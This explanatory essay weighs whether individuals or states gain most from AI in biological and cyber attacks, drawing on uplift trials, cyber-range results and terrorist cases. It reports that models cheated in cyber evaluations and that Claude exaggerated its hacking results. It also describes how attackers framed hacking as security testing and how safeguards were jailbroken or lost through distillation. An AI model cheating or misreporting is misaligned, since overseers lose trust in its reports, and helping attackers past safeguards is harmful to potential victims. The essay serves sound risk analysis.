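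The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

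Because so few people finished, the researchers afterwards fitted a Bayesian statistical model that pooled the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true multiplier lies between 0.74, which would cut the chance of success by about a quarter, and 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

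The secondary results suggest that AI gave a modest benefit, but they do not establish one, because they are secondary and some come from analyses chosen after the fact. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

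The trial also had less statistical power than planned. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It does rule out a large absolute gain in those conditions, such as the expected 22 percentage points. That is reassuring about attacks by amateurs, but only for the models available that summer. GPT-5 became available to participants just two weeks before the trial ended.

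Late-2026 models are much more capable than those tested, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. In other ways, though, the trial was easier than a real attack. It left out acquiring the materials and setting up a laboratory, and did not require participants to join the tasks into one continuous project. A real novice would have to do all of that, probably in secret.

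### Tacit knowledge or bad advice

Sceptics think the trial, like the case of Aum Shinrikyo, shows that knowing a procedure is different from being able to carry it out. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, says in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times, 2026) that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. An experienced scientist knows what healthy cells look like and what probably went wrong when they die. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which would make sense if they needed to watch somebody do the work.

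Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. If people with years of training get less help there, a chatbot seems unlikely to turn a beginner into a virologist.

The counterargument is that models have begun to supply tacit knowledge, including how to troubleshoot. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, whereas recent models working alone score between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times. A beginner whose cells keep dying can describe or photograph the problem and ask a model what to change. On this view, a beginner who has access to a model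 and enough patience to keep trying does not need an expert's experience.

But people using a model may score much lower than the model does alone. In a study by the research division of the AI company Scale AI, novices who took the same test with the help of LLMs scored 28%, about half what the models score alone. People without training may ask the wrong question, leave out an important detail, or reject a correct answer. The test also presents each problem in an expert's words, while everyday laboratory work involves ambiguous images and conflicting observations. For this reason, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks built on raw experimental data.

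A reanalysis of the trial has since weakened the sceptics' reading of it. Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the RAND Corporation examined the participants' chatbot conversations and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They concentrated on the DNA-assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments and a suitable method before doing the work by hand. A model ought to help with these choices, since they require no manual skill.

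In the original coding, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials and 56 of them requested the correct ones, yet only 12 finished the task, so the manual work looked like the main obstacle. But many participants had requested several fragments, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last recorded attempts, only 33 people used the right fragments, and 29 of those also used the right method. Since 12 of the 29 succeeded, the success rate at the manual stage could have been as high as 41%.

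Of the 60 people, 31 failed because of a wrong choice on paper and 17 failed in the laboratory. If all 60 had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose badly may also have been less skilled in the laboratory. Still, tacit knowledge is a smaller part of the explanation than it first appeared. The models in the trial often gave confident but incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and suggest that a new trial could find more uplift.

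How much AI helps an attacker depends on the manual stage, where more than half of the participants failed even with the right plan. Better advice on troubleshooting could lower that failure rate, but a written test can't show by how much. Some of the manual work was also easier than expected. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had thought would be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor.

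The dispute bears on which attackers gain most. A complete beginner can't easily tell good advice from bad, and a seasoned expert needs less of it. This suggests that AI most helps people in between, such as a graduate student working outside her own field or a well-funded group like Aum, which had chemists but no bacteriologist. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest that AI has helped trained researchers more than the novices in their study because experts can check an answer before acting on it. If they are right, AI has so far mostly helped people who already had some expertise.

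### A simulated attack on a company network

Hacking has no manual stage, and an AI agent can do most of the work itself. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploration to full control. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

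| Results published in 2026 | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| July | The two best publicly released closed models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | 1 of 10 |

The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), and the July figures come from its joint assessment with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). With only ten attempts, a rise from three successes to six could easily be luck, but a rise from none to seven would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand.

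Over a long chain of steps, small differences in skill also become large differences in the chance of finishing. If the 32 steps were independent, a model that finished six times in ten would need to succeed at each step about 98.4% of the time, and one that finished once in ten would need about 93%. So when AI makes an attacker modestly better at every step, an attack that would almost certainly have failed can become likely to succeed. And because software can be run again with little effort, a failed attempt sets the attacker back much less than a ruined batch of bacteria would.

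Money is a weak barrier here. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model AISI tested could finish the simulation on fewer than 30 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. But a run of 100 million tokens cost only about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The same paper put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. An individual could pay for dozens of attempts, while a state could pay for thousands at once against many targets.

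The simulation is much easier than a well-defended network. It has no human defenders, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and its builders included a route to the end. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI has separately reported that models cheated in all its cyber evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret. The results therefore support AISI's cautious conclusion that such models can attack small, weakly defended systems by themselves. Claude has also helped real hackers.

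Controlling a company's computers does not in itself kill anybody. AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", is closer to an attack on essential services because it includes industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but the newer version completed it in three of ten attempts in May. The last stage of an attack, turning technical success into mass deaths, remains largely untested.

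### What developers' thresholds assume about the attacker

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and in biology those thresholds largely separate help for people with basic training from help for experts. OpenAI's High level covers a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. Its Critical level covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole engineering process without people. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold similarly covers help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with a basic technical background, while CB-2 covers help with novel weapons for better-resourced groups backed by experts.

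Both companies therefore prioritise the risk of amateurs using existing weapons over that of experts using new ones. That order is reasonable for a business because few of its millions of anonymous customers run weapons programmes. But reading the levels as a ranking of attackers can be misleading, since a model below CB-2 may still save a capable state programme a good deal of time.

Anthropic's latest published judgement, in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, is that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but has not crossed CB-2. At the lower level, the companies have acted largely out of uncertainty. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all tightened their precautions because, as Hindustan Times reported, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological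 weapons. That is a sound reason for caution, but not a measurement of how much the models would help.

For cyberattacks, OpenAI's High level covers models that remove the bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or devise and execute a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. These conditions, unlike the ones for biology, hardly mention the user's skill. Once a model can carry out a whole attack, an individual and a state differ only in their access to the model, how many copies they can run and what they want to do with it.

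OpenAI began treating a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and on 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra as its first at the Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeated that judgement when the model came out two days later. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if breaking one well-protected program is easier than defeating a target with several layers of defence, but they show how much a risk rating can depend on what counts as "hardened".

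Testers usually measure these abilities with safeguards switched off, but the public gets the closed models with safeguards on. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get around the rules on hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The company also initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. An ordinary customer therefore gets less help than the results suggest, while someone who steals the model's files could get nearly all the help measured in the tests. OpenAI plans for severe cyber harm from malicious users and from unauthorised actions by Astra itself, but neither category covers an attack ordered by the company's leaders.

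## The case that individuals and small groups are the main danger

The case for fearing individuals and small groups most has five premises:

1. A few people want to kill indiscriminately.
2. Lack of skill is the main thing stopping them.
3. AI can supply the skill.
4. They can get hold of an AI that will help them.
5. The threat of punishment does not deter them.

If all five are true, a very large attack will happen eventually, because the world has billions of people and one success is enough. By comparison, there are only about 200 governments, and the risk of losing their countries partly deters them. An unknown number of individuals would not be deterred, because they would not mind losing everything.

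### Bostrom's easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the logic behind this view in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, realises there that he must keep the discovery secret. He can't, because other physicists will have the same idea and he can't persuade them to stop publishing without telling them why. Governments could close physics departments or confiscate glass, but Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and some who were merely curious would still destroy many cities.

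Bostrom calls people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even if they would suffer badly for it, the "apocalyptic residual". Their separate attacks could destroy it even if none of them could do so alone. If a million people could each blow up a city, and one in 10,000 of them wanted to, the world would lose about 100 cities. Bostrom thinks people vary so much that, for almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating, a small fraction will choose it, particularly after someone else has done it and the news has spread.

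Mass destruction can threaten civilisation even if it takes a team to carry out. Bostrom compares two projects that each take five semi-skilled people a year. One produces a single bulky, fairly small nuclear bomb, and the other produces a germ that can kill billions from one release. He thinks most cities would probably survive the first kind of project, but the second would probably bring down civilisation within a few years. He counts civilisation as devastated only if at least 15% of the world's population dies, about 1.2 billion people today, or world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

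The thought experiment shows what would follow if mass destruction were easy, but it isn't evidence that anything is making it easy. Bostrom leaves that question open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that we will never discover such a technology. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an earlier version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) was sceptical that technology is making mass destruction easier. In a later essay with Matthew van der Merwe, which Mind Matters (2021) quotes, Bostrom wrote that any "sufficiently easy" tool of mass destruction is virtually certain to devastate civilisation. That is nearly true by definition, since one could always say that a tool that didn't devastate civilisation wasn't easy enough.

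Easy nukes also remove every obstacle, including the need for rare materials and months of work, whereas an AI adviser mainly removes ignorance. Bostrom's argument therefore supports the claims about motive and deterrence, but someone who applies it to AI still has to show that ignorance is what holds attackers back.

### Amodei's version

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this case in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He starts from a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, 25 years earlier, that new technologies would give extreme individuals destructive power that only nation states had possessed. Amodei argues that this hasn't happened because ability and motive rarely occur in the same person. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, while a disturbed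 loner who would like to release one usually lacks the skill and discipline.

Amodei fears that AI will break the connection between ability and motive. If anyone can rent a "genius", a loner who wants to carry out an attack gains a virologist's abilities. Amodei imagines the AI guiding him for weeks or months, as technical support guides a customer who doesn't understand computers, and correcting his mistakes. He worries most about biology, where he thinks an attack could kill millions.

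Some invented figures illustrate how much depends on the connection between ability and motive:

| | Experts only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make the weapon | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Share of them who want mass murder | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Expected number both able and willing | 0.01 | 100 |

A thousand times as many people are able to carry out a catastrophic attack, and each of them is ten times as likely to be willing, so the expected number of people who are both able and willing rises 10,000-fold.

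Amodei thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as the means become widely available. He thinks the danger comes from small chances that add up over millions of people and several years. He also doesn't claim that individuals are the greatest danger. Another part of his essay is about AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, and he worries about authoritarian governments too. His argument is a reason to take individuals seriously, but ranking them above states requires a further argument.

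### How many people want mass death

The claim about motive is the easiest to accept. Kallenborn and Ackerman reason that if at least a handful of people want humanity to end, more must be willing to settle for killing thousands. They quote the Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, who said that he would sacrifice himself without hesitation to press a button if it meant millions would die. But people who want mass death won't necessarily work to cause it. Saying you would press a button takes much less commitment than spending a year building a weapon, and Linkola, who spent his life fishing and writing, is not known to have attacked anyone.

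A group's motive for mass murder can also rule out some methods. The radical environmental group RISE wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the earth with a small band of enlightened revolutionaries. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that such a group would avoid any weapon that left the planet uninhabitable.

They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, though they name AI among the advances that may lower the barriers considerably. They have little doubt that terrorists who obtained biological weapons could cause mass casualties, but they doubt whether any disease could kill nearly everyone, because it would have to overcome both its natural limits and the human response to it.

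Kallenborn and Ackerman also describe a route that needs no laboratory. A small group could attack a nuclear-armed state, plant evidence that a rival nuclear state was responsible, and hope that the two went to war. Faked video and audio would make the deception easier. They consider the plan very unreliable, because it needs a moment of high tension and leaders who react just as the group hopes. If it worked, though, a few people would have used states' own weapons to cause destruction on a scale that otherwise only states can.

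### Whether skilled people are less willing to kill

Amodei names some famous exceptions to his claim that people able to carry out a catastrophic attack are rarely willing to. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a mathematician. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001, was a biodefence researcher. Aum Shinrikyo recruited scientists. Amodei thinks such people become notorious because they are so unusual, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as acknowledging evidence that many terrorists are relatively well educated.

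In November 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat detained a doctor and two other men, and accused the doctor of preparing ricin. If the accusation is true, the case fits the same pattern. As a doctor, he already had more scientific training than the loner in Amodei's argument. People were making ricin long before chatbots existed, so even if he consulted one, the arrest alone could not show that the chatbot made a difference.

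The case for fearing individuals is in one respect weaker if trained biologists are as likely as anyone else to want mass murder. Many thousands of them have had relevant skills for decades, and none is known to have carried out a mass killing with a contagious disease. Either the desire is then very rare in everyone, or the work is too hard even for experts, and in both cases an amateur with a chatbot is less frightening. If biologists are unusually peaceful, as Amodei's argument requires, we can infer little about other people from their good record.

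Skill and restraint may also be connected partly through character, which AI doesn't supply. A doctorate requires years of patience with failed experiments, and so would an attack. Amodei considers a version of this argument the best objection to his view. Most individual attackers are disturbed, and many may lack the patience for a project lasting months, even with an AI to guide them. A disease might also infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't satisfy the military fantasies that many violent men have.

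He answers that this is very flimsy protection, because motives can change and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers will work hard for a long time. But the 19 hijackers had al-Qaeda's money and training, so they are an example of an organised group rather than a disturbed loner. Organisations are more patient than loners, but there are far fewer of them, and they have more people who can talk to the police.

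The whole increase in the table above could disappear if few of the able and willing people had the patience to make a biological weapon. If one in a hundred of them chose a biological weapon over a gun, and one in a hundred of those finished the work without giving up or being caught, the expected number would fall from 100 to 0.01. The number for experts would also fall, though probably by less. Nobody has measured these fractions, and a reasonable person could choose values that make the danger look either negligible or overwhelming.

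Amodei offers better evidence that AI supplies skill. He says Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thinks that, without safeguards, models were close to being able to help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process. The trial with 153 novices, which used models from the same period, gave a lower estimate. The two measures are not strictly comparable, however, and newer models are more capable than those behind either result.

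Some barriers other than skill are also weaker than one might hope. Companies that make DNA to order could refuse to supply dangerous sequences, but in an MIT study cited by Amodei, 36 of 38 such companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When Amodei wrote, American federal law did not require them to screen orders.

### Getting an AI that will help

An attacker can try to get a closed model past its safeguards or download an open-weight one. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run its most capable models with a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. Amodei says that the classifier holds up well against sophisticated attacks, but that every model can be "jailbroken", or manipulated into breaking its rules. In some models the classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. He worries that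 competitors will leave them out to save money, since they aren't required to use them.

Attackers can get around these safeguards by waiting for open-weight models to catch up with closed ones, which AISI estimated takes four to seven months in hacking. The gap may differ in biology. If it were the same, open-weight models would have caught up by the end of 2025 with Claude Opus 4, released that May, the first model for which Anthropic judged its stricter protections necessary. Safeguards on closed models would then give defenders a few months to prepare before anyone could download an equally capable model.

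In practice an individual may be further behind than that. The largest open-weight models need expensive servers, and models that run on a personal computer are often much less capable, as Broekaert and Clarke (2026) note in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a study of how Islamic State adopts technology. An attacker can rent a server, but the company renting it to him then has a customer record and may notice what he is doing.

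Privacy may attract terrorists to these models as much as the lack of refusals does. By April 2026 Islamic State supporters were discussing them on the group's own chat server. Broekaert and Clarke quote one who liked being able to ask anything without a company reporting him to "the feds". Communicating normally helps terrorists plan but raises their risk of arrest. Getting advice from a model that doesn't share their questions with anyone eases that tradeoff.

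Weaker models are also good enough for some attacks. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, argues that terrorists can use simple open models to guide drones because, unlike armies, they often don't mind hitting the wrong person. Fishman used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups and now has a company that sells safety tools to AI developers, a commercial interest he discloses. He expects such attacks within a few years, but most would be targeted killings well below the scale of a catastrophe. A few months' lag and a weaker model may still matter for the laboratory work that could kill far more people.

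### Punishment and the fear of being caught

Bostrom defines the apocalyptic residual partly by its members' indifference to what happens to them, so punishment can't deter them. Real attackers vary more, and some try hard not to be caught. Kaczynski was careful enough to evade the FBI for nearly 20 years, and Aum's leaders dismantled their weapons facilities when they expected a police raid. Attackers like these fear punishment but expect to escape it, so raising the chance of catching them would deter them more than lengthening their sentences.

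An attacker could more plausibly escape after using a biological weapon than after a bombing, because an outbreak may look natural at first and he can be far away when people begin to die. But he first has to buy equipment and practise, perhaps failing for months, and he can be caught at any point.

Punishment can also deter people who help a suicidal attacker. Fishman proposes that Congress treat deliberately adapting a model for violence as evidence of premeditation, and as material support for terrorism when someone does it for a banned foreign group. Such a law might deter a friend from preparing the model, even though it would not deter an attacker who plans to die. If the attacker can do everything alone, there is no helper to deter, which is another reason AI that replaces human helpers would make individuals more dangerous.

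### The choice of weapon

The five premises leave out a step. An attacker who is willing, able and undeterred must also prefer an elaborate weapon to a simple one, and terrorists rarely do. In a study for CSIS, Byman and Subrahmanian attribute the preference for guns, vehicles and ordinary bombs to their reliability, low cost and psychological effect. Most terrorist organisations have also shown little interest in mass-casualty biological attacks, whose effects are hard to predict. The man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had scouted the French Quarter with smart glasses, but he ran people down with a truck.

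Earlier predictions about technology and terrorism did not account for this habit. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists might attack with a few keystrokes, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Islamic State's advice on AI has been unambitious. Its Afghan branch has suggested using chatbots for tasks such as thinking up ideas for a modest-fashion business. In June 2025 the branch's magazine told readers that learning to use AI was a religious duty for every Muslim, but the branch soon withdrew that claim as a mistake.

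Terrorists' preference for proven weapons gives some protection, but perhaps not for long. They use guns and trucks because they work, and if AI made another weapon equally cheap and reliable, they would eventually adopt it for the same reason. Fishman recalls wondering in 2007 why al-Qaeda was so slow to take up social media, and within three years it was using it in earnest. Islamic State likewise took up drones after they had become ordinary consumer goods. No terrorist has yet used a pandemic weapon successfully, so others have no example to copy. If one did, Bostrom's point about imitation would apply, and terrorists who prefer proven methods would have a reason to choose biological weapons.

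The preference is also weakest among the individuals and small groups this argument is about. CSIS makes an exception for cults and nihilistic individuals, who have no supporters to lose and may want as many deaths as possible. Even for them, it expects AI to help only incrementally, for example by speeding up learning, because untrained attackers often fail through stress, inexperience or bad logistics. Overall, it forecasts a modest rise in the competence of low-level attackers rather than a large number of sophisticated plots.

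### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

The most detailed account of terrorists using AI suggests faster change than that forecast does. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two factions in north-eastern Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The university's Programme on AI Science and Policy published her study on 10 July 2026. She found that both factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and reviews after missions. Most analysts had thought jihadists were slow to adopt AI and used it mainly for propaganda.

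The Decoder reported in *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* that the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and that both had set up special AI units. Islamic State had reportedly trained Boko Haram commanders to get around the chatbots' safeguards. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that users got around some of them. Her findings are good evidence that determined people can get help even from closed models.

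It is harder to say whether the help made a difference. One former fighter told her, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). This benefit is plausible, because people who learn to make bombs by practising sometimes die. Islamic State's car bombs became worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, largely because so many of its engineers had been killed. An organisation that keeps some of its engineers' knowledge in a chatbot might recover faster from such losses. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* describes another former member's recollection that his faction learned from AI-assisted analysis to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle.

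But these are former fighters' memories, and nobody has compared their attacks with those of a similar group without AI. Commanders may also learn from defeat, without AI, that sending large numbers of men at once is a bad idea. Reports disagree about when Juelich conducted the interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner gives 2025 and 2026. The date matters because AI models improved so much over that period.

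Boko Haram is also an insurgent army with thousands of fighters, not a small group. It had the resources for special units and trainers, and it used AI to improve the kinds of attack it was already making. The study supports the claims that AI can supply some skill and that terrorists can get it, but it offers little evidence on whether a lone attacker could do the same or kill on a new scale.

### Plots by individuals

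The cases involving individuals are smaller, and no one has shown that AI was decisive in any of them. According to CSIS, Indian investigators allege in a charge sheet that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive rocket. If so, ChatGPT gave him some instruction, but so did ordinary videos, and terrorists made such weapons before either existed. ChatGPT may have saved him time without changing the number of deaths.

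In April 2025, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old supporter of Islamic State on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found no imminent plot, only ChatGPT conversations full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives. The known effect of his using AI was to give the police a record of those fantasies and questions.

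Broekaert and Clarke also report that extremists of other kinds have successfully used chatbots to plan attacks, among them an efilist, someone who believes that life is so full of suffering that it ought to end. This belief is close to the strict negative utilitarianism that Kallenborn and Ackerman had not found in any violent group. The description fits the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025. His motive was about as extreme as possible, he did not fear death, and he had access to a chatbot. The explosion killed only him and injured four other people.

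Before a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in 2026, OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations but, in Broekaert and Clarke's judgement, failed to act on them properly. A shooting requires little technical help, so the conversations mattered mainly as a warning.

Researchers know about most of these cases because a company or the police could read what the attacker had typed. Many plots that the police stop never become public, and someone who runs a model on his own computer may leave no record. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless people using ordinary chatbots. An attacker patient enough to build a biological weapon might also avoid those chatbots.

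## The case that states are the main danger

A government that wants a biological weapon can assign trained scientists to the work, give them a secure building and call the project medical or defensive research. It doesn't have to find like-minded strangers, hide from its own police or teach itself laboratory work. Many governments also have aircraft, missiles or agents abroad to deliver the weapon. People who fear states most think AI will add to these advantages, because it makes competent people more capable and because governments can train, buy or steal the best models. They also point to governments' record of using weapons of mass destruction.

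Filippa Lentzos, an expert on science and international security at King's College London, made this argument about biological attacks to the Guardian in October 2026. According to enikos.gr's *MI5*, a Greek account of the Guardian's article, her most serious concern today is organisations and states that already have experienced scientists, high-containment laboratories and equipment. They still need expertise, she said, but AI strengthens the expertise they have. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account, adds that she thinks AI could help researchers identify genetic changes that make a pathogen more dangerous. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) had earlier observed that headlines about chatbots gave the impression that sophisticated biological weapons were coming within any malicious person's reach.

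Her argument ranks expert teams above amateurs as a danger, but it doesn't quite rank states above everyone else. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* says that companies and some university laboratories, as well as states, could alter what an existing virus does. States are harder to stop, though, because police can raid a company's laboratory but a government that wants a weapon controls the police.

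### What AI adds to a state's expertise

Protein design is an example of how AI could multiply expertise. According to War on the Rocks, the biggest change for one common task has been that a larger share of designs work in real life, rather than that the designs are better. If that share rose from 1% to 10%, a laboratory that can test 200 designs would expect 20 successes instead of two, and could pick the best. Someone who can test only one would still probably fail.

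If a single success is enough, however, the gains are closer. The laboratory's chance of at least one success rises by 13 percentage points, from 87% to nearly 100%, and the lone tester's rises by nine, from 1% to 10%. Lentzos's argument is therefore strongest for work that needs the best of many candidates, such as trying to make a pathogen worse than any existing one.

States also differ in how much AI could help them. According to the University of Cambridge's *understanding ai enabled biological threats hype hazard and governance*, AI's usefulness depends on the stage of the work, what the attacker can already do, and the attacker's "absorptive capacity", or ability to use new knowledge. A mature weapons programme has little to learn about known agents. Iraq's programme before 1991 had laboratories and staff but never mastered some of the later steps, so better advice might have helped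 it more than it would have helped the Soviet Union. The largest gains may therefore go to governments that have a programme but lack some of the necessary expertise.

Governments can get good models by developing them, buying access or relying on companies under their authority. Those companies may copy foreign models through distillation, training one model on the answers of a better one. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of its Claude models since December 2025, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of doing this covertly. It attributes over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba alone, and warns that the copies don't inherit Claude's safeguards. It saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Alibaba and several of the other companies release open-weight models, which individuals can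 use too, so distillation adds less to states' lead over individuals than it otherwise would.

### The MI5 speech

The Guardian's article followed the annual speech of Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, on 13 October 2026. According to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*, he gave more weight to biological weapons than to any other misuse of AI, though he described the danger as "not yet realised". Answering questions afterwards, he distinguished the risk that AI would help "comparatively low sophistication actors" from the risk that it would generate new pathogens. He said many terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for 25 years and had found them hard to get. McCallum did not single out states when he discussed the weapons that could kill the most people, and the attackers he described most clearly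 were terrorists.

He discussed states mainly when describing MI5's present work. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* reports that he said the agency's caseload of state threats had quadrupled in ten years and that Russia was "aggressor number one". MI5 now counters as many state threats as terrorist ones, according to LBC's *'In this new world, we should expect to be tested'* (2026). But most of the state activity he described was espionage, political interference and sabotage, often by hired criminals. Although the caseload is good evidence that hostile governments are active in Britain, it is much weaker evidence that any of them is planning a mass killing there.

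Hacking figures need similar care. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed hostile states for 75% of cyberattacks on the country's infrastructure. Those attacks can include attempts to steal documents. The centre also expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old equipment across essential services. Criminals can exploit such flaws too, so this forecast gives no particular reason to fear states more.

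### Suspected biological weapons programmes

In its 2025 report on arms control compliance, the US State Department concluded that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, and that Iran has not abandoned its intention to research biological agents for offensive purposes. It also concluded that China had an offensive programme until at least the late 1980s, and that American officials could not determine whether China had eliminated it. All four countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and deny breaking it.

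The public versions of these judgements contain little of the evidence behind them, and American intelligence agencies have made large errors in both directions. In 2002 they reported that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, but nobody could find one after the invasion. In the 1980s they badly underestimated the Soviet programme until a senior scientist defected. The assessments are a good reason to believe that several governments have kept the ability to make biological weapons, but that doesn't mean those governments intend to use them. A government may keep such a programme as insurance, or because it suspects its rivals have one.

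### Espionage with Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a hacking campaign by a group it labels GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind it. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. They got Anthropic's AI model, Claude, to help by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work, while people intervened at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

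Some security researchers doubted that the campaign was as novel or as autonomous as Anthropic suggested. The company had not published technical traces that would let other defenders check its account, and the hackers had relied mostly on freely available tools. Anthropic itself acknowledged that Claude exaggerated its results, for instance by claiming to have login details that didn't work. Even if the 80% to 90% estimate is right, it measures only how much labour the hackers saved, and skilled people might have broken into just as many organisations without Claude.

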